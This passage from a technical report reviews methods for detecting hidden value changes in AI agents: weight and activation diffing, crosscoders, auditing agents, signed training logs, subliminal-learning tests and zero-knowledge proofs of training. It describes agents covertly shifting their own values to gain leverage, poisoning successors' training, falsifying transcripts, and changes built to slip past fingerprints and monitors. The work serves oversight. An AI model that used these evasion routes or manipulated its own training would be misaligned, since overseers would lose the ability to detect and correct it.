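3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and keep the 100 most frequent.

A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes gives the word "cake" a slightly higher probability, even in texts about other subjects. The effect may be too small to show in its answers, but it adds up over 30,000 positions.

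The researchers tried this on an open replica of the model that human teams had audited in the experiment by Marks and co-authors. Its trainers had given it 52 false beliefs about how AI systems are scored in training, such as that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to hide them. The resulting list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate". Running the method on Spanish and multilingual texts produced colour words, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish, and running it on maths problems revealed another belief. An overseer should therefore run the method on the committee's own papers as well as on web text.

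Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 beliefs when they matched words to them. An auditor who didn't know them might not connect the word "decimal" to any belief. The list also gives only topics. If words about project Q rose to the top of X's list, the overseer would know to ask about Q, but only the answers would show whether X now likes Q less, and by how much.

### Differences in weights

A computer can check in minutes whether two versions of an agent have identical weights. If they differ, subtracting one set from the other leaves billions of small numbers that mean nothing on their own. *Watch the Weights* (2025) breaks this difference down into patterns (its singular vectors), ordered by how much of the total change each accounts for. The largest patterns correlate strongly with the model's newly acquired behaviours. An auditor can monitor how active a pattern is while the model works,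 or suppress it. None of this requires the training data. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains small add-on networks to describe in words the behaviour a weight difference has introduced.

Another approach is to train two models a little further and compare how quickly each picks up a behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this by adjusting 3% to 25% of a model's weights. Models that already have a hidden tendency need less training to show it than otherwise identical models without it. The method distinguished such pairs in cases where supplying the first words of the model's answer did not.

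An overseer might look for a concealed plan to restore old values after a vote by briefly training a copy of X toward its old score for Q and measuring how quickly it relearns that score. But X might relearn it quickly just because it held that score a month ago. The overseer would need a control, such as a copy of the old X that the overseer had trained to score Q lower.

### Differences in internal activity

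In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They give both versions the opening tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, subtract the old version's middle-layer activations from the new version's, and average the differences over all the texts.

To translate this average into words, they insert it into a prompt and record which tokens the model produces next. They also steer the new model with an exaggerated version of the average while the model answers an ordinary request. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "high", and the steered model answered an unrelated request with a pitch for high-growth stocks. This resembles the case that worries an overseer under the Nash rule, where an agent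 gains by becoming more willing to take risks.

Another model had developed a preference for cats after further training only on lists of numbers. The average difference between the model and its earlier version translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", so comparing versions can reveal a new preference that nobody would find by reading the training data.

The researchers tested the method on 33 models in which they or others had planted false facts, bad advice, a love of cats, or a secret word in a guessing game. An investigating agent built on GPT-5 had to work out the subject of each model's fine-tuning.

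| What the agent had | Found the broad subject | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions and no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences helped a lot, but the agent still usually missed the details. The details matter in a summed-score vote because only a large enough drop in X's score for Q brings leverage.

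### Features found only in the later version

A crosscoder works like a sparse autoencoder but covers two models with a single list of features, so a feature that only one model uses marks a difference between them. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss such features because their training favours features that help to describe both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve part of the list for each model alone. On artificial data, where they knew the real differences, this found more of them but also produced more false ones. They accept that trade-off because a missed feature can do more harm than a false alarm.

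In real models, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Turning the first up or down changed how much Qwen censored its answers. These are large differences between models from different companies. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes within one model, and it adapts the method to look for them. A drop in X's score for one project would be such a change.

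An overseer who has no earlier copy of the agent could compare it with other models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, build an atlas of 65,536 features from four models. They describe a new model's activations as well as they can using the atlas, then use a separate list of features to cover whatever it leaves unexplained.

To test this, Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B: promoting a made-up dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, and arguing for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the leftover features by how much more active each was in answers that showed the objective than in control answers. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs, and on average such features were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active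 as in the controls. On Mistral, the best match from an ordinary sparse autoencoder came 12th and the best from a crosscoder came 9th. When Wu and Che suppressed the top six leftover directions, the share of answers showing the objective fell from 100% to zero, and the control answers still did not show it.

These results are less impressive as a test of detection than they look, because the ranking began with answers in which the objective was already obvious. Anybody who read many recommendations for Lunaria Mousse would have noticed the problem. The atlas helped by showing where in the network the behaviour came from. An overseer would need to suspect X's treatment of Q before using the method this way.

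An overseer who doesn't suspect a specific change has many features to review. Mistral had 2,939 active features outside the atlas and Qwen had 6,723, with nothing planted in either model. One group in Qwen concerned emergency powers and restrictions on the media. Suppressing it cut the share of Qwen's answers on social issues that stressed law and order from 100% to 42%. A routine update to one model probably changes fewer features than differ between two companies' models, but an overseer could still have hundreds or thousands to review, nearly all harmless.

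The results also depend on which models are in the panel. Wu and Che warn that Qwen's political features might no longer stand out against a panel of more closely related models, and that whatever all the panel members share counts as normal. If every negotiating model on the market had learned never to settle for less than half, that behavior would count as normal in an atlas built from them.

### Auditing agents that look for harmful fine-tuning

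*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) is one of the few studies comparing a model with its earlier version that report how often the method raises false alarms. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune their models, and attackers can use this to remove a model's safeguards with training data in which each line looks harmless on its own. The researchers gave an auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, the training data and the models from before and after fine-tuning, and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10. They ran it 20 times on each of eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs.

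| What the auditing agent could do | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Question both versions | 1.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Do both | 20.3% |
| Do both, and adapt a set of harmful requests to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| Use all the tools, including summaries of the data and a programming environment | 56.2% |

Questions alone were almost useless because most of the attacked models misbehaved only when a request came in a particular form, such as a cipher or a message that opened with a trigger word. The agent could often find the right form in the training data. A single agent that could question the models and read the data caught 5.6% of the attacks with no false alarms. That rate rose to 49.4% when ten such agents reported to another agent, which could investigate further before giving the final rating.

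The false-alarm rate comes from 100 audits of five harmless jobs, so 1% is a single audit. Some high ratings of harmless jobs had some basis. For instance, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text had become a little less reliable at refusing harmful requests, though its answers to them made little sense.

Even if the rates held in general, most alarms would be false when strategic changes are rare. Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 updates and ten of them are attempts to gain leverage. At these rates, the audit would catch about six of the ten and also flag about ten of the 990 harmless updates.

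An overseer would also have to give the auditing agent a different question. Egler and colleagues asked about harm, but an agent that scores Q at 0.05 instead of 0.6 breaks no safety rule. The auditing agent would need to know the committee's decision rule and check whether the update changes X's scores in a way the rule rewards.

### Are planted changes easier to find?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from changes that researchers planted, and Minder and colleagues warn that their success may be weak evidence about other kinds of training. If every training text is about cakes, a network can improve its predictions by keeping the subject of cakes active all the time, and their method detects that constant activity. When they mixed the training texts for their false-fact models with an equal amount of unrelated text, their agent no longer identified even the broad subject on average.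 Even one part of unrelated text to ten parts of the original texts weakened the traces considerably. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Kocher and colleagues did better than this method at every level of dilution they tried, up to two parts of unrelated text to one.

Value drift over months of varied work is more like training diluted with other data than training on a single topic, such as cakes. An agent or owner who wanted to hide a change could also dilute the training on purpose, though dilution made the training less effective in one of the models that Minder and colleagues tested.

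In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) study model organisms, which are test models with a deliberately planted change, and show that how readable a trace the change leaves depends heavily on how researchers plant it. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to show a bias when answering multiple-choice medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. On a scale where 1 means no readable trace in the activation differences, every model they trained without mixing in other data scored at least 0.989. Models that learned false facts about baking from synthetic documents scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

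X's change is much more like the medical bias than the baking facts. It affects which of several listed options X picks in certain situations, and little else. The method that found the broad subject in 91% of models with planted changes might therefore find nothing in X.

A smaller difference between two versions doesn't always mean a weaker change in behaviour. When Wang, Bau and Wallace blended the weights of one biased model with those of the original, four parts to one, the bias stayed about as strong as before, though the model moved closer to the original in other respects, such as medical accuracy.

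Test models can also make auditing look harder than it is. Crude training damages a model's general abilities, and the damage can obscure what the researchers planted. Across 19 versions of a small model, the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour more readily in versions that had kept more of their general knowledge. Models trained with chat data mixed in, a version of what Minder and colleagues recommend for realism, copied the layout of that data. Bulleted lists made up 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Since the training recipe affects what each tool finds, even a ranking of the tools may not carry over to an agent that changed during its work.

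### Changes outside the weights

If X edits its memory file, the old and new weights are identical and a comparison of weights shows no difference at all. Activations on web text will match too, unless the auditor loads each version's memory first. A line-by-line comparison of the two files shows exactly what X wrote, but it can be hard to tell from the text how much a note will affect X's scores. The overseer therefore has to run complete agents, and can swap their parts to find where a change is located. Suppose the results are these:

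| Weights | Memory and instructions | X's score for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.60 |
| Old | New | 0.05 |
| New | Old | 0.60 |
| New | New | 0.05 |

Here the change comes entirely from the memory or the instructions, and swapping those separately would show which. If the score had dropped only in the last row, the drop would require both the new weights and the new text. This is true of one of the attacks that Egler and colleagues studied, in which the attacker fine-tunes a model on harmless exchanges under an instruction that names it the "Absolutely Obedient Agent". The model then obeys harmful requests when that instruction is present, so an auditor who tested the new weights with the old instructions would miss the attack.

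### The baseline copy and the list of legitimate updates

A comparison shows only what changed after someone saved the baseline. Egler and colleagues assume that the model was harmless before the fine-tuning they audit. The saved copy must include the agent's memory, its instructions and the program that connects them to the model, and the overseer needs some assurance that nobody has altered the copy since.

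Comparing an agent with a much older version can still reveal a recent change. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their test, this time comparing the model with its base version, from before any chat training. Their investigating agent identified the planted facts about as well as before, so the narrow recent change was detectable despite the much larger change from chat training. They did not repeat this test with diluted changes, which leave weaker traces.

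The overseer also needs a list of legitimate updates, because some differences are expected. Suppose X's owner fine-tuned it last month on new accounting rules. The overseer can apply the same update to the old copy and compare X with the result. Only the remaining differences then need an explanation. Training usually involves some randomness, so the overseer should repeat the update several times to see how much the results vary. If five updated copies score Q between 0.52 and 0.61, a score of 0.50 from X would justify a second check at most, but the update could not explain a score of 0.05.

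This works only if the list is complete. If the owner left a legitimate update off the list, its effects would look like a change X had made to itself. The comparison would also miss a real change if X had slipped a few examples of its own into the accounting data, because an overseer who reused that data would reproduce X's change in the updated copies.

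## Records of how an agent was trained and altered

A training record describes the data, the steps, and the people or programs that produced an agent. If it shows where each training example came from, it could expose the examples that X slipped into its own accounting update. Unlike a test, it can cover the time before anyone had reason to be suspicious.

### What the record has to contain

Developers often keep poor records even of which data they used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites an initiative that found licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. Tracing a change of values takes much more than a list of datasets:

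| Part of the record | What it should contain | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every example, its source, and the rule for selecting it | Forty accounting examples came from X itself |
| Reward signals | The scoring program and the scores it gave | X scored higher whenever P won |
| Checkpoints | The weights before and after each training run | X's score for Q dropped during the March run |
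| Instructions and memory | Each edit, with the old and new text | X deleted a note in favour of Q |
| Orders | Who or what requested, prepared and approved each change | The owner approved an update that X had proposed |

Reward signals are easy to overlook. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose A's developer scores it by the share it wins in practice bargains that apply the Nash rule to A's measured values. Training will then tend to make A less cautious, because less cautious versions win larger shares. The scoring program explains this change in A's attitude to risk, even though nobody asked for it and no training text mentions it.

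Checkpoints help to narrow the search. If the developer saved 64 of them, and X's score for Q dropped once and stayed low, the overseer can find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which it dropped by testing just six. The overseer then has to read only the training data used between those two checkpoints.

Records of memory edits need more context than records of training runs, because an agent may make dozens of edits in a day. Each entry should include what the agent read before the edit, which is evidence about its motive.

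### Signatures, hash chains and append-only logs

A record is of little use if its owner can rewrite it after a dispute begins. The standard protection starts with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

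A developer signs a model by hashing its weights and signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those weights. The signature provides no information about the model's values.

In a hash chain, each entry in a record includes the hash of the entry before it. If an agent's owner deletes the entry for a training run in March, the hash in the April entry no longer matches the entry before it. The owner could recalculate April and everything after it, so somebody else has to hold a copy of the latest hash to detect the change. With an append-only log, outsiders receive the latest hash at regular intervals and check that each new version of the log still begins with the old one.

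*Atlas* (2025) combines these tools for machine learning. At each step from data preparation to deployment, a program signs a description of what went in and what came out. Each description also includes the hashes of its inputs' descriptions, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. The descriptions are all stored in a log that verifiers can read.

Such a log would stop X's owner from quietly changing the history once the committee has announced its rule. It would also help establish a baseline. If an outsider has held the hash of X's memory file since January, nobody can pass off a file edited in June as the January version.

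But the log can't show that an entry was true or complete when its author wrote it. Suppose X's owner ran two training jobs in March and logged only one. If the log includes the hash of the weights before and after every logged job, a verifier will notice that the next job starts from weights no logged job produced. The owner can avoid this by logging the final weights as the result of the one declared job. Every signature and hash will then be valid, and a verifier could discover the false entry only by repeating the declared job or demanding a cryptographic proof of it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* similarly uses provenance records to establish which datasets were eligible and proofs to establish which batches the training actually used.

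A signed false entry at least stays in the log under the signer's name, which may deter a developer that expects a later audit. It is less of a deterrent to an agent with access to the developer's key, because the agent has less to lose.

### Reading the data or questioning the model

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) offers the clearest comparison of records with inspection. Lamerton and Roger studied versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in three sizes, that secretly favour one politician. When a user with extreme views wants to help that politician, the models encourage drastic and harmful action in about 70% of conversations. When the user has moderate views or wants to help a different politician, the models almost always behave like ordinary assistants.

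The researchers tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and versions of the three that worked best in AuditBench. They collected 30 responses for each technique and model, and checked by hand every response that a judging model had flagged. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what sort of user set off the behaviour. Once they knew the politician's name, the best result for any technique on any model was 17%, and many results were still zero.

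The auditing program Petri did no better without the name. Even when Petri was given full information about what to look for, its results were hard to interpret, because the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations.

Lamerton and Roger then had a monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 conversations from each training dataset on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They gave it no hint about politics. In three of the datasets, the researchers had diluted the planted conversations with ordinary ones.

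| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, planted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The models trained on these three datasets still showed the behaviour in 55.5% to 64.5% of the relevant conversations. Black-box techniques detected it at most 3.3% of the time, even when the auditor knew the name.

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that were planted. It doesn't measure how many planted conversations the monitor missed, and Lamerton and Roger don't report that number. But 100 random conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 planted ones on average, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the planted conversations.

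Precision seems to have fallen mostly because there were fewer planted conversations to find, while the monitor flagged two harmless ones in every sample. Lamerton and Roger suggest that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, but at this rate a sample from a completely clean dataset would also produce about two. If one conversation in a thousand were planted, a monitor that read 100,000 conversations might flag 40 of the 100 planted ones and about 2,000 harmless ones. These rates are rough because they rest on 15 flagged conversations in total.

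Reading the data still gives a large advantage, as it did in Egler and colleagues' audits, because in both cases the data contains the situations that bring out the hidden behaviour.

An auditor without the data could try every plausible politician with every plausible condition. With 50 politicians, 20 conditions and 20 test conversations per pair, this would take 20,000 conversations. An overseer of a vote among P, Q and R has far fewer possibilities to try. Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that examine a network's internal activity, but they think such methods might succeed where black-box techniques failed.

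The monitor also had an easier job than an overseer looking for leverage would have, because encouraging a user to commit violence would alarm any reader. Any monitor that didn't know about the vote would give a rating of 1 to an accounting example that makes project Q look slightly less attractive.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

Training data can carry a preference without showing it, so a monitor may find nothing even when it checks for that preference. Cloud and co-authors discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats their experiment. The researchers instruct one model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a second model on the remaining lists, without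 the instruction. When asked about its favourite animal, the second model often names cats.

The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. The instruction slightly changes the probability of everything the teacher writes, including the digits. When the student starts from the same weights, training it to match those digits can also give it the teacher's love of cats. The pattern is spread so thinly over thousands of lists that language models inspecting the data in Cloud and co-authors' tests couldn't tell which animal the teacher favoured.

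Later work has extended the finding beyond numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows the same effect in models that process images, and the effect grows stronger as the student trains on more of the teacher's data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats it as one form of covert influence, in which a student picks up a bias from data where a human reader or an AI judge finds little or no trace of it.

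A teacher model passes a bias to a student most reliably when both come from the same model, but Draganov and co-authors (2026) found a form of transfer that works across model families. Their teachers answered ordinary questions concisely, and the researchers removed every explicit mention of the bias. Jürß and Liò (2026) report in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* that none of the filters tried removed the bias reliably, even when the bias was known. They also cite work in which a preference survived faithful paraphrasing of the text and was passed on even by text that argued against it.

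Another method needs no teacher-written text. Aden-Ali and co-authors (2026) selected examples from a real dataset of preferred and rejected answers by how well they agreed with a hidden instruction. The selected examples looked unrelated to the instruction, but models trained on them moved toward following it. Every example is genuine, so a record of the selected dataset could be accurate in every line without showing this influence, which comes from leaving other examples out. The record must therefore include the original pool and the selection rule.

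How much an overseer should worry depends partly on how robust the effect is, and Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. In their experiments, it appeared when they trained a small set of add-on weights (LoRA, a common and inexpensive form of fine-tuning) but disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the standing instructions. In one test, they trained the student with a line that identified it as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers about animals when given the same line, but in only about 1% when the line identified it as Qwen.

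This is only partly reassuring for a committee member. An agent usually works under the same standing instructions for months, so its instructions during an update may well match those during the vote.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, also found that a dataset can carry a preference even when a model trained on it doesn't pick it up. Two Llama 3 models showed almost no subliminal learning under the usual training method, but did show it when trained differently. A dataset that leaves one student model unaffected may therefore still affect another.

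These experiments concern favourite animals, attitudes to political figures, flattery and general misbehaviour. They don't show that a dislike of one project, or a taste for risk in bargaining, would pass through unrelated data strongly enough to change a vote.

### Looking for a pattern in the whole dataset

Since no single example shows the preference, Hu and colleagues examine all of them together. They look for the instruction that would make the model most likely to produce the whole dataset. If the teacher followed the instruction s*, the average error of the model under some other instruction s is

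error(s) = H + D(s*, s).

H measures how unpredictable the teacher's own answers are and doesn't depend on s. D measures how much the answers under s differ from those under s*, the teacher's instruction. D is zero when s equals s* and, under mild conditions, positive for every other instruction. So the teacher's instruction fits its data better than any other, even if the data contains only numbers.

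Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the method, SALVE, searches in two stages. It first adjusts a block of numbers that takes the place of an instruction until the model predicts the dataset well. It then asks the model to put that block into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, the resulting instruction named the right animal. When GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed instructions instead, it never named the animal. One of its proposals described a solver of numeric puzzles, and to a reader the data does look like the output of one.

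SALVE was less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its activations. On the selected examples of preferred and rejected answers, it worked for some models and not others. But when Hu and colleagues diluted the number lists with unbiased ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the dilution at which students began to pick up the preference. An overseer would want this from a test, because a trace too weak to affect the student matters much less.

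Jürß and Liò use a simpler method that needs no access to a model's weights. A text-analysis program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They subtract the numbers for a clean answer to the same question, average the differences over the dataset, and find the 20 closest terms in a large vocabulary. When they knew which model was the teacher and could use it to generate the clean answers, a term related to the hidden bias appeared 97% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 7%. When they didn't know, the figures were 57% and 11%.

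The terms usually reveal a broad subject, such as religion for a bias toward Catholicism. They don't show whether the dataset favours or opposes the subject, so an overseer might learn that X's training data relates to Q but not whether it would raise or lower X's score. Jürß and Liò also tested only datasets in which every answer came from a biased teacher, whereas a real update would probably mix sources.

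Both methods work better when the record identifies the teacher, and an honest entry about the teacher would often make them unnecessary. Anybody can see the love of cats in the instruction that the teacher received, even though nobody can see it by reading the number lists. When a model generated the data, the record should therefore include that model's exact version, instructions and memory.

### When AI systems do the training

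Increasingly, the teacher, the person running the update and the author of the log entry may all be AI systems. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a human supervises. Anthropic says Claude doesn't yet work fully autonomously in any area it measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages. The figure doesn't measure how much of the work affects the values of future models.

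People can read only a tiny part of what large numbers of agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One automated monitor checks their actions before they happen, and another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those transcripts reach a human each week.

A training log may not show whether an agent changed itself or its developer changed it. Suppose an engineer asks for a version of an agent, X, that is better at accounting. A copy of X writes 10,000 practice examples, starts the training run and drafts the log entry, and the engineer approves the result after reading a summary. The new version scores option Q at 0.05. The copy may have wanted Q to lose. Or it may have disliked Q slightly and passed this on by accident, since it and the model it was training share the same starting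 weights. Or the engineer may have wanted Q to lose and told the copy so in a conversation that nobody logged. In all three cases, the log could show the same accounting update approved by the engineer.

X authored the change only in the case where its copy chose to make Q lose. To tell the cases apart, the record has to show who requested the update, who produced the data, and what the engineer saw before approving the update. "Claude" or "X" is too vague to identify the agent, because thousands of agents may run on the same weights with different instructions and memories.

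The overseer can also use the record to run an experiment. It can have an unrelated model write new accounting examples, train the checkpoint from before the update on them, and score Q again. If the drop does not recur in several repetitions, it probably came from the copy's examples. Paraphrasing the old examples would not be enough, because preferences can survive paraphrasing. The experiment can locate the source of the change, but it cannot establish whether the copy intended it.

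An agent that prepares its successor's training may also be able to falsify the record of that training. The post *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could poison the training of future models, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had already falsified small parts of their transcripts. The programs that load training data and save memory files should therefore write the log automatically, in a place where the agents can't edit it. An agent's summary can be added to explain these entries, but the overseer shouldn't rely on it.

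Outsiders could check that the log matches what is happening. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. They might notice a training run missing from the log. But they would face the same volume of work as the staff, and The Decoder reports that human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

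In a vote, the overseer can act before settling who the author was. It can use the last version from before X, or any copy of X, began to prepare its own training data as the baseline, and run the leverage test on the whole line of versions since then. If the later versions' values lead to better results, judged by the baseline's values, than the baseline's own values would, the committee can use the baseline's scores while it investigates who was responsible.

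## Proving that a training history is complete

If X's owner runs two training jobs but logs only one, and records the final weights as that job's result, the log is false even though every hash and signature in it is valid. To rely on the log, an overseer has to establish that no undeclared updates were made between the baseline and the weights now in use.

The declared history is complete if its steps alone turn the baseline weights into the present ones, because that leaves nothing for an undeclared step to have done. The proof therefore doesn't have to cover everything the owner's computers did in March, which may include hundreds of experiments unrelated to X. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which presents a system for auditing fine-tuning by an outside provider, states the task formally. The client already trusts the hash of the starting weights θ₀, and knows the dataset and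 the settings, such as the learning rate. It has to verify that T training steps on that dataset, under those settings, lead from θ₀ to the weights θ_T that the provider claims. For X, θ₀ is the baseline and T is the total number of training steps since then.

### Replay, statistical checks and zero-knowledge proofs

The most direct check is replay: an auditor repeats the declared steps and compares the results. Repeating a whole run takes as much computation as the original, so for long runs auditors repeat only randomly chosen parts, starting from saved checkpoints. They need the weights, the data and suitable hardware. Repeating the same steps correctly may still give slightly different numbers, because computers round as they add and different chips add in different orders. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that force every machine to use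 the same order and others that tolerate small differences. Forcing the order can slow training down, while tolerating differences makes some cheating possible.

Statistical checks test for traces of the declared data in the model. For a while after a training step, a model predicts the text from that step unusually well. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use this to test whether a series of checkpoints fits the declared order of the data. The check is fairly fast, but Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that it often misses added data. An overseer needs to find that added data, but the declared examples leave their traces whether or not the trainer added any. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites work showing that for large models, tests on a finished model can't reliably determine whether a particular record was in the training data.

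A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince an outsider that a computation followed the declared steps without revealing the weights or the data. The trainer first publishes commitments, short fingerprints that fix the weights and data without disclosing them. It then expresses the training step as a huge set of equations and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy them. The verifier can check this proof without working through every equation. For example, it can check a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the trainer must answer with a formula that fits its earlier answers. A trainer who began with a false total would almost certainly fail one of the rounds. This works well for neural networks because most of their computation consists of such sums.

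Producing a proof of training takes the trainer a lot of computing time. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training, and Liu and Sharma cite a proving time of under a second per update for 10 million parameters. Language models are much larger. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. One reason is that the proof has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. For a single step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these numbers take up about 2.9 terabytes, so the prover has to handle one layer at a time. Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most.

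According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), earlier systems saved time by proving only randomly chosen steps. They can therefore miss a false step, just as sampled replay can. The same review notes that these proofs don't hide the training procedure, which many developers treat as a trade secret.

Other proofs leave out the training path. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, base theirs on how close the trained model is to an optimum. Xia and colleagues describe a proof that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, and the work it requires doesn't grow with the number of training steps. These proofs are poorly suited to finding undeclared updates, since X could do its accounting as well as its owner claims and still have had extra training about project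 Q.

### The chained record in Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, from September 2026, combines sampled replay with a compressed fingerprint of the weights. They built it so that researchers could prove which data a model had trained on. A recording program runs alongside the training program on the trainer's own machine and writes a certificate in six steps:

1. It records hashes of the starting weights, the optimizer state (running averages that help determine the next update) and the update program, along with a number that is valid for one run only.
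2. Before each update, it records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
3. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
4. Only then does it decide at random whether to replay the update. A replay must reproduce the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record together with the hash of the previous record, and then replaces the signing key.
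6. When the trainer releases a model, it records a hash of all the weights and the values of some randomly chosen ones.

The verifier checks that the fingerprints recorded after each update match those recorded before the next one. An extra update between two records would break this match, and extra training after the last record would change the hash of the final weights. A dishonest trainer therefore has to hide the extra training inside a recorded update. The trainer might record a batch of accounting examples but change the weights in some other way, and only a replay of that update would expose the mismatch.

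The fingerprint must be small enough to compute at every update. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the much smaller result. If it reduces a row of 1,000 weights to 10 numbers, a change that leaves all 10 numbers the same must alter at least 11 weights. The program also limits the size of the update program, since a trainer could otherwise hide training data inside it.

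The certificate contains a hash of every passage of a fixed length in the training data. An overseer could use these hashes to check whether the committee's papers on Q, or notes that X wrote, were in the data. The hashes match only exact wording, so this check would miss a paraphrase.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With a 2-billion-parameter model on two processors and 1% of updates replayed, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Checking the certificate needs only one ordinary processor core, so the trainer does nearly all the extra computation.

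The system's weak point is that the recording program runs on a machine the trainer controls, and a trainer who extracted its keys could sign anything. Liu and Sharma therefore scramble the code that holds the keys, and they assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or alter it. They gave the program to an AI model, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a false certificate that would pass. It failed to do so in eight hours, but they did not carry out a full professional security audit. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the program would withstand a trainer with money at stake and months to try. A stricter version of the design replaces the scrambled code with a cryptographic proof that the recording program ran correctly, but the speed figures come from the faster version, which uses scrambled code.

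The verifier also needs the complete starting weights and optimizer state, and the method assumes that nobody has hidden anything in them. The method can show that X's present weights come from the baseline, but the overseer still has to choose a trustworthy baseline.

### How many false records would replay catch?

If the program replays each update with probability p, and k of the recorded updates are false, the chance that it replays at least one of the false ones is

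1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 1%, that is about 10% for 10 false updates, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

The formula assumes that replaying a false update always exposes it, which is true if the change shows up in the fingerprint. But the certificate reveals the fingerprint's fixed directions, so a trainer could try to design a change that the fingerprint misses. If the optimizer state also matches, detection then depends on the one weight that the replay compares. According to Liu and Sharma's proof, the chance of catching such an update is only p times the share of the weights that it changed:

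| False updates | Change shows in the fingerprint | Hidden change to half the weights | Hidden change to a tenth of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% |

If a trainer could hide a change to a single row of a billion-weight model, the guaranteed chance of detection would be practically zero.

The experiments are more encouraging than this bound. Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's answers on chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint and its other answers the same. The fingerprint still differed measurably in every case they plotted. In a separate test, random changes that the fingerprint missed had almost no effect on the model's output.

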